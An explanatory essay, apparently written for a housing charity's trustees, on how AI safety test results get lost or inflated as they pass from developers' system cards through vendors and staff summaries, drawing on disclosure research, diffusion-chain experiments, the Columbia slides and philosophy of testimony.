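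This defence is reasonable for the agencies in the study, many of which had a privacy officer or an IT manager who could continue the conversation. But the researchers recruited people who were already active in the coalition, where they also volunteered themselves, so the vendors and agencies in the study are probably more conscientious than most. A housing charity with 40 staff may never follow up on the form. Its operations manager could still ask what the vendor tested the product on and what it scored, and wouldn't need statistics to notice if the reply contained no number.

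### What developers report and leave out

The vendors complain that they can't see into the models they buy, which raises the question of how much the developers publish. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and compared them with 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They also interviewed ten people who work for developers, both companies and nonprofits.

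The researchers scored the reports on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of those who label data and moderate content. The scale ran from 0 to 3:

| Score | What the report contains |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing on the subject |
| 1 | A vague mention, such as "we check for this" |
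| 2 | A concrete result, with too little about the method |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the result and put it in context |

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outsiders' evaluations. Only 15 of the developers' 186 release reports (about 8%) contained anything on working conditions. The category that got the most attention was sensitive content, which includes hate speech and violence and is closest to the charity's worries. Even in that category, release reports averaged 2.0 for Google, 1.33 for Anthropic, 1.29 for OpenAI and 0.45 for the French developer Mistral. A vendor that builds on one of these models often has little more than a sentence to pass on.

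The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably makes outsiders look better than they are. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for work on each subject, and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards, so nearly everything they found would have had a detailed result to score. A developer got a zero for every subject its report skipped. Outsiders also concentrate on popular models, so a vendor that uses an obscure one may find no outside evaluation. The researchers also point out that they recorded whether results were reported and didn't judge the quality of the tests, so a developer could score 3 for a detailed account of a poor test.

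Developers' reports have become less detailed over time on some subjects. Reporting on environmental costs scored an average of 2.25 for the four models in the sample released in the third quarter of 2022, and 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. But the average score for reporting on sensitive content rose from 0.55 to 1.36 between the second and third quarters of 2025. Because each quarter includes so few models, the averages depend heavily on which developers released one.

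Interviewees from developers openly gave commercial and political reasons for these gaps. One said that companies often run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies reported nothing about the environment because it had become a touchy subject. Some gaps have more innocent causes, since several subjects lack good tests and smaller developers lack the staff to create them. One interviewee thought toxic language got so much attention because business customers worry about their reputations. If that is right, developers publish more when customers ask for it.

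When a developer's report has no result for a test, buyers can't tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and left out a result it disliked. The report is selective only in the second case.

### Why buyers should read silence as bad news

Economists have an argument that buyers needn't be helpless here. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. It is usually called the *unravelling* argument, because once the best sellers disclose information, the others find it increasingly hard to stay silent.

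Suppose five vendors sell similar chatbots. Each knows what share of test conversations about self-harm its chatbot handles well, and the shares are 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. Buyers know these five figures but not which vendor has which. A vendor can publish its true figure or say nothing, but it can't lie.

If all five say nothing, buyers can only expect the average, 70%, from each of them. The vendor with 90% is better than that and gains by publishing. The remaining four average 65%, so the vendor with 80% now looks worse than it is and publishes too. The process continues:

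| Figures of the vendors still silent | What buyers expect of a silent vendor | Who publishes next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 70% | The vendor with 90% |
| 80, 70, 60, 50 | 65% | The vendor with 80% |
| 70, 60, 50 | 60% | The vendor with 70% |
| 60, 50 | 55% | The vendor with 60% |
| 50 | 50% | Nobody |

If buyers assume that any vendor that doesn't publish has the worst possible result, every vendor except the worst has something to gain by publishing. Buyers can then infer the worst vendor's result too, so all the results become known without a disclosure law.

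The FactSheets don't fit this argument, because more than half of the vendors gave no performance results, and they can't all have been the worst. Several of the argument's assumptions do not hold in this market.

Publishing test results can hurt a vendor, as vendors in the FactSheet study explained. A vendor that would lose more to competitors than it would gain from buyers won't publish even a good result, so buyers can't assume that every vendor that doesn't publish is a bad one.

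Buyers also don't know whether a silent vendor has a figure to publish. Every vendor in the example had run the test, but many real vendors haven't. Buyers who think that most silent vendors have never tested will therefore overrate a vendor that is hiding a terrible result.

Vendors can also choose which measure to report. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5 did far better on single messages about self-harm than on whole conversations, and Anthropic published both results. A vendor with similar scores could publish only the single-message score and look fully open, and a buyer who had never heard of conversation tests wouldn't notice the omission. Buyers' suspicion of missing results can push vendors to disclose them only if buyers know which results to expect.

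#### An experiment on scepticism

The remaining assumption is about the buyers. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested it in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). They had people play a game in pairs. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

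Senders in this game pay nothing to reveal a number, always have one to reveal and can't switch to a more flattering measure. If the unravelling argument were right about how people behave, any sender who stayed silent would have a 1, and receivers would guess 1.

Senders revealed their high numbers and tended to withhold low ones. Receivers who were shown no number were not sceptical enough and guessed too high. Jin, Luca and Martin also asked the players what they expected of each other. The senders' expectations were accurate on average, so they had good reason to think that hiding a low number would benefit them. The receivers seem to have underestimated how much senders were hiding. Their guesses largely followed from their own expectations, so carelessness or an inability to work out the answer is unlikely to be the main explanation for their high guesses.

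Repeated feedback helped players in the laboratory game, but buyers of AI products rarely get any. The charity will probably buy one chatbot in several years. It will never learn what the vendors it rejected left out of their brochures, and it may not learn what its own vendor left out unless a tenant comes to harm. The trustees' decision differs greatly from a game with numbers from 1 to 5, but it is also much more complicated, and even in the game people were not suspicious enough when information was withheld.

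If the trustees' vendor has published nothing about full conversations with the finished chatbot, it most likely hasn't tested any, though it may have tested some and disliked the results. Either way, the trustees have no evidence that the chatbot can handle a distressed tenant over several messages, and they should ask the vendor for some before they vote. If they rejected every vendor that hadn't published such results, they would sometimes turn down a small firm with a good product and no testing budget.

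### When a developer changes its threshold

A report can also mislead people who compare it with an earlier one. If a developer announces twice in a row that its model is below a danger threshold, most readers will assume that the threshold has not changed.

Anthropic changed one of its thresholds in May 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for models that could help somebody develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April and version 3.3 on 26 May. Two days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 with a system card that applied the new wording. The old and new thresholds differ in several ways:

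| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much the model helps | It gives significant help | It replaces scarce expertise that perhaps a few hundred people have |
| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| How much of the work it covers | Making or obtaining a weapon, and using it | The whole process from design to use |
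| How much damage the weapon could do | Far more than COVID-19 | As much as COVID-19, or more |

In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic calls this a clarification of what it had always intended. It adds that its earlier arguments for why a model fell below the old threshold would also hold for the new one.

thezvi disagrees. In his reading the new threshold is "strictly harder" to cross, so Anthropic weakened its policy and should have said so. He doubts that a lack of world-class specialists is the only barrier that matters, and thinks that a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier ones. He can see why Anthropic might prefer the new threshold, though he considers it too high. His main complaint is about the word "clarification", since the policy itself calls the change a revision.

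He is right about the word. On its web page listing the versions of its policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that version 3.3 "revises our threshold" to better track the threat the company is worried about. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the same verb. The log describes the changes in version 3.1 as "mostly clarificatory", so Anthropic could have used that milder description for version 3.3 but didn't. In Anthropic's defence, the entry for version 3.1 also mentions substantive changes that the company made to better reflect its intent. The company evidently thinks it can change the substance of a threshold while clarifying what it meant.

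However, "strictly harder" is an overstatement. The old threshold required a weapon far worse than COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons that are only as bad. A model that could stand in for a leading specialist and help a team build a weapon as bad as COVID-19 would cross only the new threshold. Still, the new threshold is most likely harder to cross in practice, because a model can give significant help long before it can replace one of the world's leading specialists.

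Anthropic's reassurance about its earlier arguments also means only that models below the old threshold are below the new one. It doesn't rule out that Opus 4.8, the first model Anthropic assessed under the new wording, is below the new threshold but above the old one. Opus 4.8 probably isn't above the old threshold, since Anthropic judged that it did not exceed the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which was assessed under the old wording, and thezvi doesn't believe it crosses the old threshold either. But readers have to work this out themselves because Anthropic didn't state that the model was below both thresholds.

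Anthropic printed the old and new thresholds side by side in the card, which is how thezvi found out about the change. Few vendors or charities would read that far into the card. Its executive summary doesn't mention the new threshold and says only that catastrophic risks remain low.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold. In version 3.4 of the policy, released in July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for the automation of AI research. It would no longer count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors kept the overall pace of progress constant. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had been hard to turn into something it could measure. If a company never revised a badly drawn threshold, its reports would be easier to compare over time but less useful.

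These thresholds have little to do with a housing charity, but a developer can change its limit for unsafe answers about self-harm in the same way. Suppose it accepts a failure rate of up to 1% for one model and up to 2% for the next. Each time, it announces that the model met its requirements, and a vendor copies both announcements into its fact sheet. The newer model may fail twice as often as the older one, but a trustee reading the fact sheet would see only that both models passed.

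## How results change when staff summarise them

When the charity's manager writes that the model "passed its safety tests", the trustees receive the conclusion without the evidence, so they can't tell how strong the evidence was. Researchers who study organisations call this *uncertainty absorption*, a term from March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958).

Every organisation needs staff to summarise results, but a trustee who doubts a summary's conclusion has no evidence to check it against. The trustee can only ask the manager, who never had the evidence either.

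### One result in four documents

The developer's result might appear in a system card, then on the vendor's sales page, then in the manager's memo, and then in the minutes of a meeting where the trustees discuss the chatbot before voting.

| Document | What the reader finds there | What has changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System card | "We sent the model 300 single messages about self-harm, in English, and found no unsafe answers." | The messages and answers stay with the developer. |
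| Sales page | "The developer tested the model on self-harm and found no unsafe answers." | Lost conditions: the number of messages, the language, and the fact that each message stood alone. |
| Memo | "According to the developer, the model passed its safety tests." | Widened scope: one test on self-harm has become "safety tests". |
| Minutes | "The chatbot has no safety problems." | "Not found" has become "absent", and the developer's claim has become a fact. |

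Each summary leaves out information that readers need to ask useful questions. A reader of the system card can use the rule of three to work out that the model may still fail on up to 1% of such messages. The sales page omits the number needed for that calculation, and its readers have no particular reason to ask about long conversations or other languages. A trustee reading the memo doesn't know that the test was about self-harm, and may assume that somebody also checked the model for bad advice about evictions or leaks of personal data. The word "passed" also suggests that the test had a pass mark, which the developer never mentioned.

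The minutes are the worst of the four, partly because they will last. A trustee who joins next year, or an insurer, will find in them a statement by the charity about its own chatbot. Unlike the memo, the minutes don't name the developer, and nothing in them shows that the statement started as a developer's claim about a different system.

The manager can defend the memo by citing the sales page, which the vendor can defend by citing the system card. The errors become obvious only when somebody compares the minutes with the system card, and nobody has a reason to do that.

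### Passing a risk along a chain of people

Psychologists have measured how quickly this kind of loss happens. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how information about triclosan, a common antibacterial chemical with disputed side effects, passed along 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain read six media articles for three minutes each, then talked about triclosan with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to the third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 items of information through them.

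In one chain described in detail, the first person mentioned 30 items. Thirteen reached the next position and three reached the end, all of them distorted. People along the way added seven items, two of which survived. Across all the chains, the losses were heaviest at the start, and after that an item had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step. Messages in different chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the items in one chain's first message were missing from another chain's first message, and by the tenth position this rose to 87%. One chain ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

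Written messages also lose content as people pass them on. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, had 154 people, arranged in 14 chains, pass on written messages about nuclear energy or food additives. At each step, a statement about nuclear energy had a 37% chance of being dropped, and a statement about food additives had a 35% chance.

The system card attaches three conditions to the charity's result: the messages were about self-harm, they were in English, and each stood alone. The result is then retold three times before it reaches the minutes. If each condition independently has a 20% chance of being dropped at each retelling, the chance that all three survive is 0.8^9, or about 13%. If the chance of being dropped is 36%, that falls to about 2%. These figures are only illustrations, because a manager with the sales page on the desk can copy a number exactly, while people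 talking from memory can't. Still, even if each retelling usually keeps most of the conditions, at least one will usually be missing from the minutes.

#### Why the charity's message became more reassuring

In both experiments the messages became more alarming on average, whereas the charity's message became more reassuring. A finding from the triclosan study could explain both changes. People who thought triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements and keep the frightening ones, and people who thought it fairly harmless tended to do the reverse. The correlation was modest (0.25), and the researchers measured these opinions after the conversations, so the conversations may have influenced them. When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated the process, a balanced message passed between worried people soon matched their initial view.

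The vendor wants a contract and the manager wants a shorter phone queue, so both presumably hope the chatbot is safe. If people adjust messages towards what they already believe, the message should become more reassuring as it passes along the charity's chain. This is an extrapolation, since the participants had nothing to sell and no queue to shorten. A manager who distrusts AI might well make the message more alarming instead.

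Other experiments have found that reassurance spreads more easily than warnings. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, participants could tell their neighbours in a network that a situation was safe or dangerous. "Safe" signals spread significantly faster than "danger" signals, and whether a signal was true made no meaningful difference to its speed, so false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. In a similar experiment, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, people played several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false "safe" signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings spread further in later rounds. Experience seems to help, but the charity's trustees may lack it because they are buying their first chatbot.

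#### Going back to the original

A trustee might hope to undo these changes by reading the system card. Jagiello and Hills tested something similar. At the sixth position in each chain, one person received only the previous person's message, while another also received the original articles. Those who saw the articles distorted 20% of the statements they passed on, compared with 61% for those who didn't.

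But they did not write significantly less negative messages. In the nuclear chains, the messages remained more negative than those at the start, even though the articles contained equal numbers of positive and negative statements. With only seven chains per topic, Jagiello and Hills could easily have missed a moderate improvement. If the result carries over, a trustee who opens the system card after reading the memo will get more of the details right but may still come away with the memo's overall impression. People who already knew more about the subject passed on less negative messages, which suggests that knowledge offers some protection, but the trustees have very little knowledge to draw on.

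### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Staff who summarise results may also leave out unwelcome findings that they fully understand. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the *MUM effect* in 1970, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to rule out obvious reasons for silence, such as the messenger expecting punishment or reward.

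*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, a 1979 field study, tested the effect on strangers. Researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card had good or bad news for its addressee, either important or trivial. Finders returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the news was important, and not in Madrid. They seem to have been reluctant to deliver bad news even though they had no relationship with the recipient to protect.

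*It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports a later experiment with 309 people that compared giving good and bad news in person, by text message and by email. People were more reluctant to give bad news, whichever channel they used. The results fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a wish to look good. If that is right, managers won't find it any easier to be frank in a memo than at a meeting.

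The MUM effect probably has little to do with the loss of the words "single" and "in English". The manager didn't see them as bad news, and may never have seen them. The effect would matter more if the manager asked the vendor about full conversations and heard that the chatbot had done poorly in them. By then the manager might have spent weeks on the purchase and told the trustees that it was going well. "The vendor is still working on longer conversations" would be true, and much easier to write than "the chatbot gave bad advice to a distressed user".

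### Summaries written by AI

Staff with a 300-page system card to read can now ask an AI model to summarise it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how AI summaries affect the claims in a text. It compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were abstracts and full articles from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*.

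They looked for three ways a summary can go beyond its source. It can replace a statement about particular people with one about a whole category. It can put a past result into the present tense, so that what happened in one study seems to happen generally. Or it can turn a description into advice. All three could easily happen to the charity's result. "The model gave no unsafe answers to 300 messages" might become "the model handles self-harm safely" and then "the model is suitable for services with vulnerable users".

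One of their examples is an abstract about the diabetes drug dulaglutide. It reported that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and gave details of their other treatment. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It left out the doses, the comparison and the 26-week period, and added the word "safe".

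Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The models' summaries of the same 100 abstracts contained many more:

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, plain request | The same, when told not to introduce inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries from three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may have backfired much as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it, but they didn't test this. Setting the models to give less random output reduced the problem considerably, but many chat services don't let users change that setting.

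A summary counted as broad even if it only changed "was associated" to "is associated", and the researchers didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. The 93% figure for LLaMA therefore doesn't show how many of its summaries were wrong. The researchers describe AI summaries as nearly five times as likely as expert-written ones to contain broad conclusions, but this compares odds, not probabilities. If half of the experts' summaries contained one, about 83% of the AI summaries would.

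Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, while they list ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that overgeneralised. But with a plain request, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad summaries out of 100 and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41. That difference of one summary put the models on opposite sides of a statistical cutoff, although both had about twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts. Someone who reports that Claude "doesn't overgeneralise" would be treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that there was no difference.

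The researchers tested their newest models in March 2025, and a manager who asks for a summary in late 2026 will probably use a later one. Most of the newer models in the study overgeneralised more than the older ones, so it isn't safe to assume that later releases have fixed the problem, though the study doesn't show that they still have it. A system card is also very different from a medical abstract, because it has hundreds of pages and a model has to choose which parts to summarise.

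### The slides about Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers spent part of the flight working out whether it had done serious damage, and managers concluded that it hadn't. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

Boeing's engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater and presented their findings to NASA on PowerPoint slides. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprinted one of the slides in its August 2003 report, with comments by Edward Tufte, a specialist in the presentation of information. The slide was headed "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Tufte pointed out that "conservatism" referred to the choice of models used to predict damage, not the predicted damage. A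 manager would naturally take the heading to mean that the engineers had been cautious and that the heat-resistant tiles were probably fine.

The most important fact was at the bottom of the slide. The tests behind the model had used pieces of foam of about 3 cubic inches, and the engineers estimated that the piece that hit Columbia measured 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as much. (Later analysis reduced this to about 400 times.) They wrote that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database", but they used "significant" or "significantly" four other times on the slide for quite different things, and a manager could not tell that this one mattered most.

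The tests also appear to have covered only tiles, as the heading partly indicated. According to the Board's account on Spaceflight Now, the fatal breach was in the leading edge of the wing, which is protected by reinforced carbon panels instead. Today reported that a Board member had found no record of any test of foam against these panels, although Boeing's engineers had explicitly ruled out concern about them. Tufte's comments on the slide criticise other people's loose wording, but they also blur the distinction by blaming damage to the tiles for the destruction of Columbia.

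The engineers had cut their briefing to fit the schedule, and it took 40 minutes. The Mission Management Team, one level up, spent three minutes on the subject. Tapes of the meetings show the team's leader hurrying to conclude that there was no "safety-of-flight" issue. Managers also turned down the engineers' request for pictures of the wing, which might have settled the question.

The Board concluded that information is abbreviated and simplified as it moves up a hierarchy, losing explanations and supporting evidence. It could easily see how a senior manager might read the slide without realising that it addressed a threat to the crew's lives. The Board also received similar slides when it asked for reports, and it criticised NASA for routinely using slides instead of technical papers.

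The slide wasn't solely responsible for the loss of Columbia. Worried engineers had exchanged emails that never reached the management team, and the team's leader seems to have made up her mind before the briefing. Managers under pressure to keep to a schedule might have ignored even a much clearer heading. Boeing still stood by its work in February 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*. But the Board judged that the information available during the flight was enough to determine what the foam had done to both the tiles and the wing panels, according to a finding reproduced by Spaceflight Now.

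NASA was slow to change how it presented such information. Edward Tufte's *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports* examines slides from a later shuttle flight. NASA made them after spending, by his estimate, over a billion dollars on the foam problem. He found that the main slides often left out numbers and units, while the back-up slides were better. The people with the least time presumably saw only the main slides.

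### When a short summary helps

Tufte proposed replacing the heading on Boeing's slide with "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". His version has nine words, the same as Boeing's, so length wasn't the problem with the original. A manager who had time to read only the heading would have learned that the tests couldn't answer the question, and might have asked what could.

The medical summaries support the same conclusion. Doctors who summarised clinical studies for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for other doctors, did not make significantly broader claims than the articles themselves. Some summaries may still have done so, but the result suggests that people can shorten a technical text without exaggerating it, at least when they and their readers know the field.

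The charity's manager has no such background, which is the main reason care and honesty aren't enough. A careful manager would check the memo against the sales page, find that they agree, and send it. To notice that something was missing, the manager would have to know that a model can do well on single messages and badly in conversations, as Claude Fable 5 did without the claude.ai instructions. To anyone who doesn't know this, "single" looks like a technical detail that can be left out to save busy trustees time.

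The manager also can't control what the trustees conclude. If they read "The model passed its safety tests", they probably won't ask which tests. The vendor's engineers would ask, so the same sentence might do little harm in a memo to them.

With the system card and a little guidance, the manager could have written this instead:

> The developer sent its model 300 separate English messages about self-harm and found no unsafe answers. We have seen no test of the vendor's chatbot or of longer conversations.

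These two sentences would help the trustees understand their position better than the whole system card would. The developer has never heard of the vendor's chatbot, so it can't mention that a test of it is missing. The manager can point this out without using statistics, by comparing what the developer tested with what the charity is about to buy. Copying out every caveat in the card would be less useful, because the trustees would probably skip most of them, including the one about longer conversations.

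## When it is reasonable to believe a second-hand safety report

A report isn't unreasonable to believe merely because it is second-hand, since people learn most of what they know about subjects such as medicine and history from others. Suppose the manager sends the trustees the better memo, describing the developer's test accurately and admitting that the charity has seen no test of the vendor's chatbot. The trustees still can't check any of this. They have to take the manager's word for what the system card contains, and the developer's word for what happened in the test.

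### Reliance, trust and justified belief

People *rely* on a claim when they act as if it were true. They *trust* someone when they take that person's word, expecting honesty and care. Their belief is *justified* when they hold it for good enough reasons. Reliance, trust and justified belief usually occur together, but each can occur without the others.

An organisation can rely on a product, trust its vendor, or have a justified belief that the product is safe, without doing the other two. A clinic whose receptionist has walked out might rely on a booking chatbot for the weekend because patients need some way to book, even though the practice manager distrusts the vendor and doubts that the product is safe. A head teacher might trust an old friend who swears that the tutoring software he sells is safe, without asking for evidence, although the school can't afford the software and will never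 use it. A council officer might read two careful outside tests of a translation tool and justifiably believe that it is safe, although she wouldn't take the vendor's word for anything and the council has no use for the tool.

The charity's trustees are voting on whether to rely on the chatbot. They could doubt that it is safe and still approve it on condition that staff read every conversation with a distressed tenant, or believe it is safe and reject it because it costs too much.

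Confusing trust with justified belief is more dangerous. The trustees may have years of evidence that their manager is honest, which is a good reason to think the memo contains no lies. But that evidence gives them little reason to think the chatbot is safe, because an honest manager can be wrong about its safety.

Some philosophers think trust can justify a belief more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the *assurance view*, on which a speaker who tells you something guarantees it to you personally, and this guarantee helps to justify your belief without being evidence. Jennifer Lackey objects that an eavesdropper who hears the same words, and knows as much about the speaker, seems to have just as good a reason to believe them. If she is right, a vendor's personal promise lets the trustees blame the vendor if the chatbot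 turns out to be unsafe, but gives them no better reason to believe that it is safe.

### An argument for going ahead

Written out in full, the case for approving a system on the strength of a memo has five premises:

1. The developer tested its model competently.
2. The developer reported the result sincerely and fully.
3. The relay kept everything that matters to the decision.
4. The configuration that the developer tested resembles the one that the organisation will use.
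5. The remaining risk is acceptable.

If all five premises are true, the organisation may proceed. But trustees who are fairly confident of each premise can easily be too confident of the conclusion. If they are 90% sure of each of the first four, and the four are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9^4, or about 66%.

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) defends second-hand belief against the ideal that rational people think for themselves. Hardwig argues that if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a claim, B can have good reasons to believe it too. B doesn't need A's evidence and may not be able to understand it. His main example is a physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors wouldn't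 know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number, so they couldn't rationally believe their own paper if second-hand belief were always irrational.

Hardwig allows longer chains, in which B relies on C's opinion of A, but he insists that a sound chain must end with somebody who has the evidence. The charity's chain for the claim that the model gave no unsafe answers to 300 English messages ends with the developer, which ran the test. But as far as the trustees know, nobody has tested whether the chatbot is safe for the charity's tenants. If the memo led them to believe it is safe, they would be relying on a chain that doesn't end with anyone who has the evidence.

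### Taking someone's word

Philosophers disagree about how much a listener needs to know about a speaker before believing them. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) quotes Tyler Burge's generous principle that people are entitled to accept what others present to them as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason not to. On Burge's view, they don't need any experience of how often speakers are right.

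Everyday examples give some support to Burge's view. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Young children could hardly learn from their parents if they first needed evidence that their parents were reliable.

Listeners are no longer entitled to believe a report once they find a good reason to doubt it. In one of Goldman's examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. You may believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The charity's vendor would be much like that speaker if it told the trustees that its chatbot handles distressed tenants well without having tested this. A trustee who knows that the vendor wants the contract arguably has a second reason for doubt.

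Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, rejects any general right to believe speakers without assessing them, calling it "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She considers a speaker trustworthy about a statement if they are sincere and know enough about that point that what they sincerely say would be true. Listeners may assume sincerity if they watch for signs of dishonesty. They may assume competence only on everyday matters, such as what somebody had for breakfast or where they work, because people are nearly always right about these. On other subjects, a listener needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

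By this standard, the trustees can take the manager's word that the system card gives a figure of 300 messages, since anybody can copy down a number. But they have no reason to think that the manager can judge whether the model is safe, so they can't take the manager's word that it is.

Staying alert may be less useful than Fricker hopes. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from research on lie detection that people who monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness do about as well as people who trust blindly. Other researchers dispute this. If Michaelian is right, the trustees will learn little from how the vendor's salesperson comes across in a meeting. They can still find out about competence by asking factual questions, such as whether the vendor has seen the developer's 300 messages. (It hasn't.)

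Lackey takes a middle position, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She thinks listeners need some reasons of their own, strong enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational, and the speaker must actually be reliable. The trustees could therefore do everything right and still lack a justified belief because of a fault in the chain they couldn't detect.

These views differ less than they seem on the charity's question. Fricker and Lackey would both want the trustees to have some specific reason for believing a claim about safety, and Burge's principle probably wouldn't cover a vendor that is trying to win a contract and has no test to cite. None of them would require the trustees to investigate the manager before believing that the card mentions 300 messages.

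### Judging an expert from outside

The first premise is that the developer tested its model competently. The trustees can't assess this directly, because they couldn't recognise a sensible set of test messages or a reliable grader. Hardwig concedes that laypeople can spot only the more obvious quacks, since recognising an incompetent doctor generally takes a doctor's knowledge.

Goldman is more hopeful. He argues that people who can't follow an expert's reasoning can still find evidence about the expert, and he lists five kinds:

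| Kind of evidence | Where the trustees might find it | The difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arguments between experts | A rival vendor's criticisms, and the first vendor's answers | A polished speaker can seem better informed than they are |
| Agreement from other experts | Outside studies of the same model | Some of those who agree may only be repeating the developer |
| Experts' appraisals of the expert, including credentials | Specialist reviews of the developer's testing | A certificate may cover something else, such as data security |
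| Interests and biases | Who paid for the test, and who gains from a good result | The developer and the vendor both gain |
| Track record | Whether the developer's earlier claims held up | Failures in private conversations rarely become public |

Goldman wrote about choosing between two experts who disagree, but the charity has heard from only one side. The trustees could ask a competing vendor what it thinks of the test. A competitor would have a strong incentive to point out that nobody has tried long conversations with the finished chatbot, and the trustees could tell whether the first vendor had an answer without knowing any statistics. Goldman thinks that an expert who rebuts every objection, while the other side leaves objections unanswered, probably knows more. He puts much less weight on how quick and fluent the replies are.

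He suspects that track records may be the best evidence, because claims that only an expert can assess today may become easy for anyone to check later. For example, ordinary people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

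A vendor's track record is much more useful for claims that customers can check themselves, such as whether a chatbot gives the right office hours, than for claims about safety. If the chatbot gave 20 unsafe answers a year, each would come in a private conversation with somebody who may not recognise bad advice or want to complain about it. The vendor could then truthfully tell its next customer that it had received no complaints.

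*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether laypeople who face conflicting experts can reliably reach a better justified judgement. That may be too pessimistic for simple cases, such as when a vendor cannot answer an obvious question, but it is a fair warning to a trustee who has read a little about AI and feels able to settle a dispute about grading methods.

The trustees can still accept part of the premise about competence without much research. Sending a model 300 messages and counting the answers marked unsafe isn't difficult for a company that trains models. It is much harder to judge whether the grader could recognise a bad answer to a suicidal person, and the trustees know nothing about the grader.

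### Honest reports and full reports

Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome or seems to be acting in bad faith. He thinks such suspicions matter more for laypeople than for the expert's peers, who can examine the arguments and will detect a colleague's bias. The developer wants to sell access to its model, so the trustees have grounds for suspicion, and they can't examine the arguments.

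Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues reviewed published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have sponsored work on more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove that they distorted anything. But unless the choice of drugs explains the whole gap, readers should give a company's good news about its own product somewhat less weight than the same news from an outsider.

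Organisations should give a developer's unfavourable results more weight than its favourable ones. Anthropic, for example, had no obvious commercial motive to report that Claude Fable 5 did poorly in conversations about self-harm when tested without the claude.ai instructions. Publishing such results also gives readers some reason to believe the developer's better ones.

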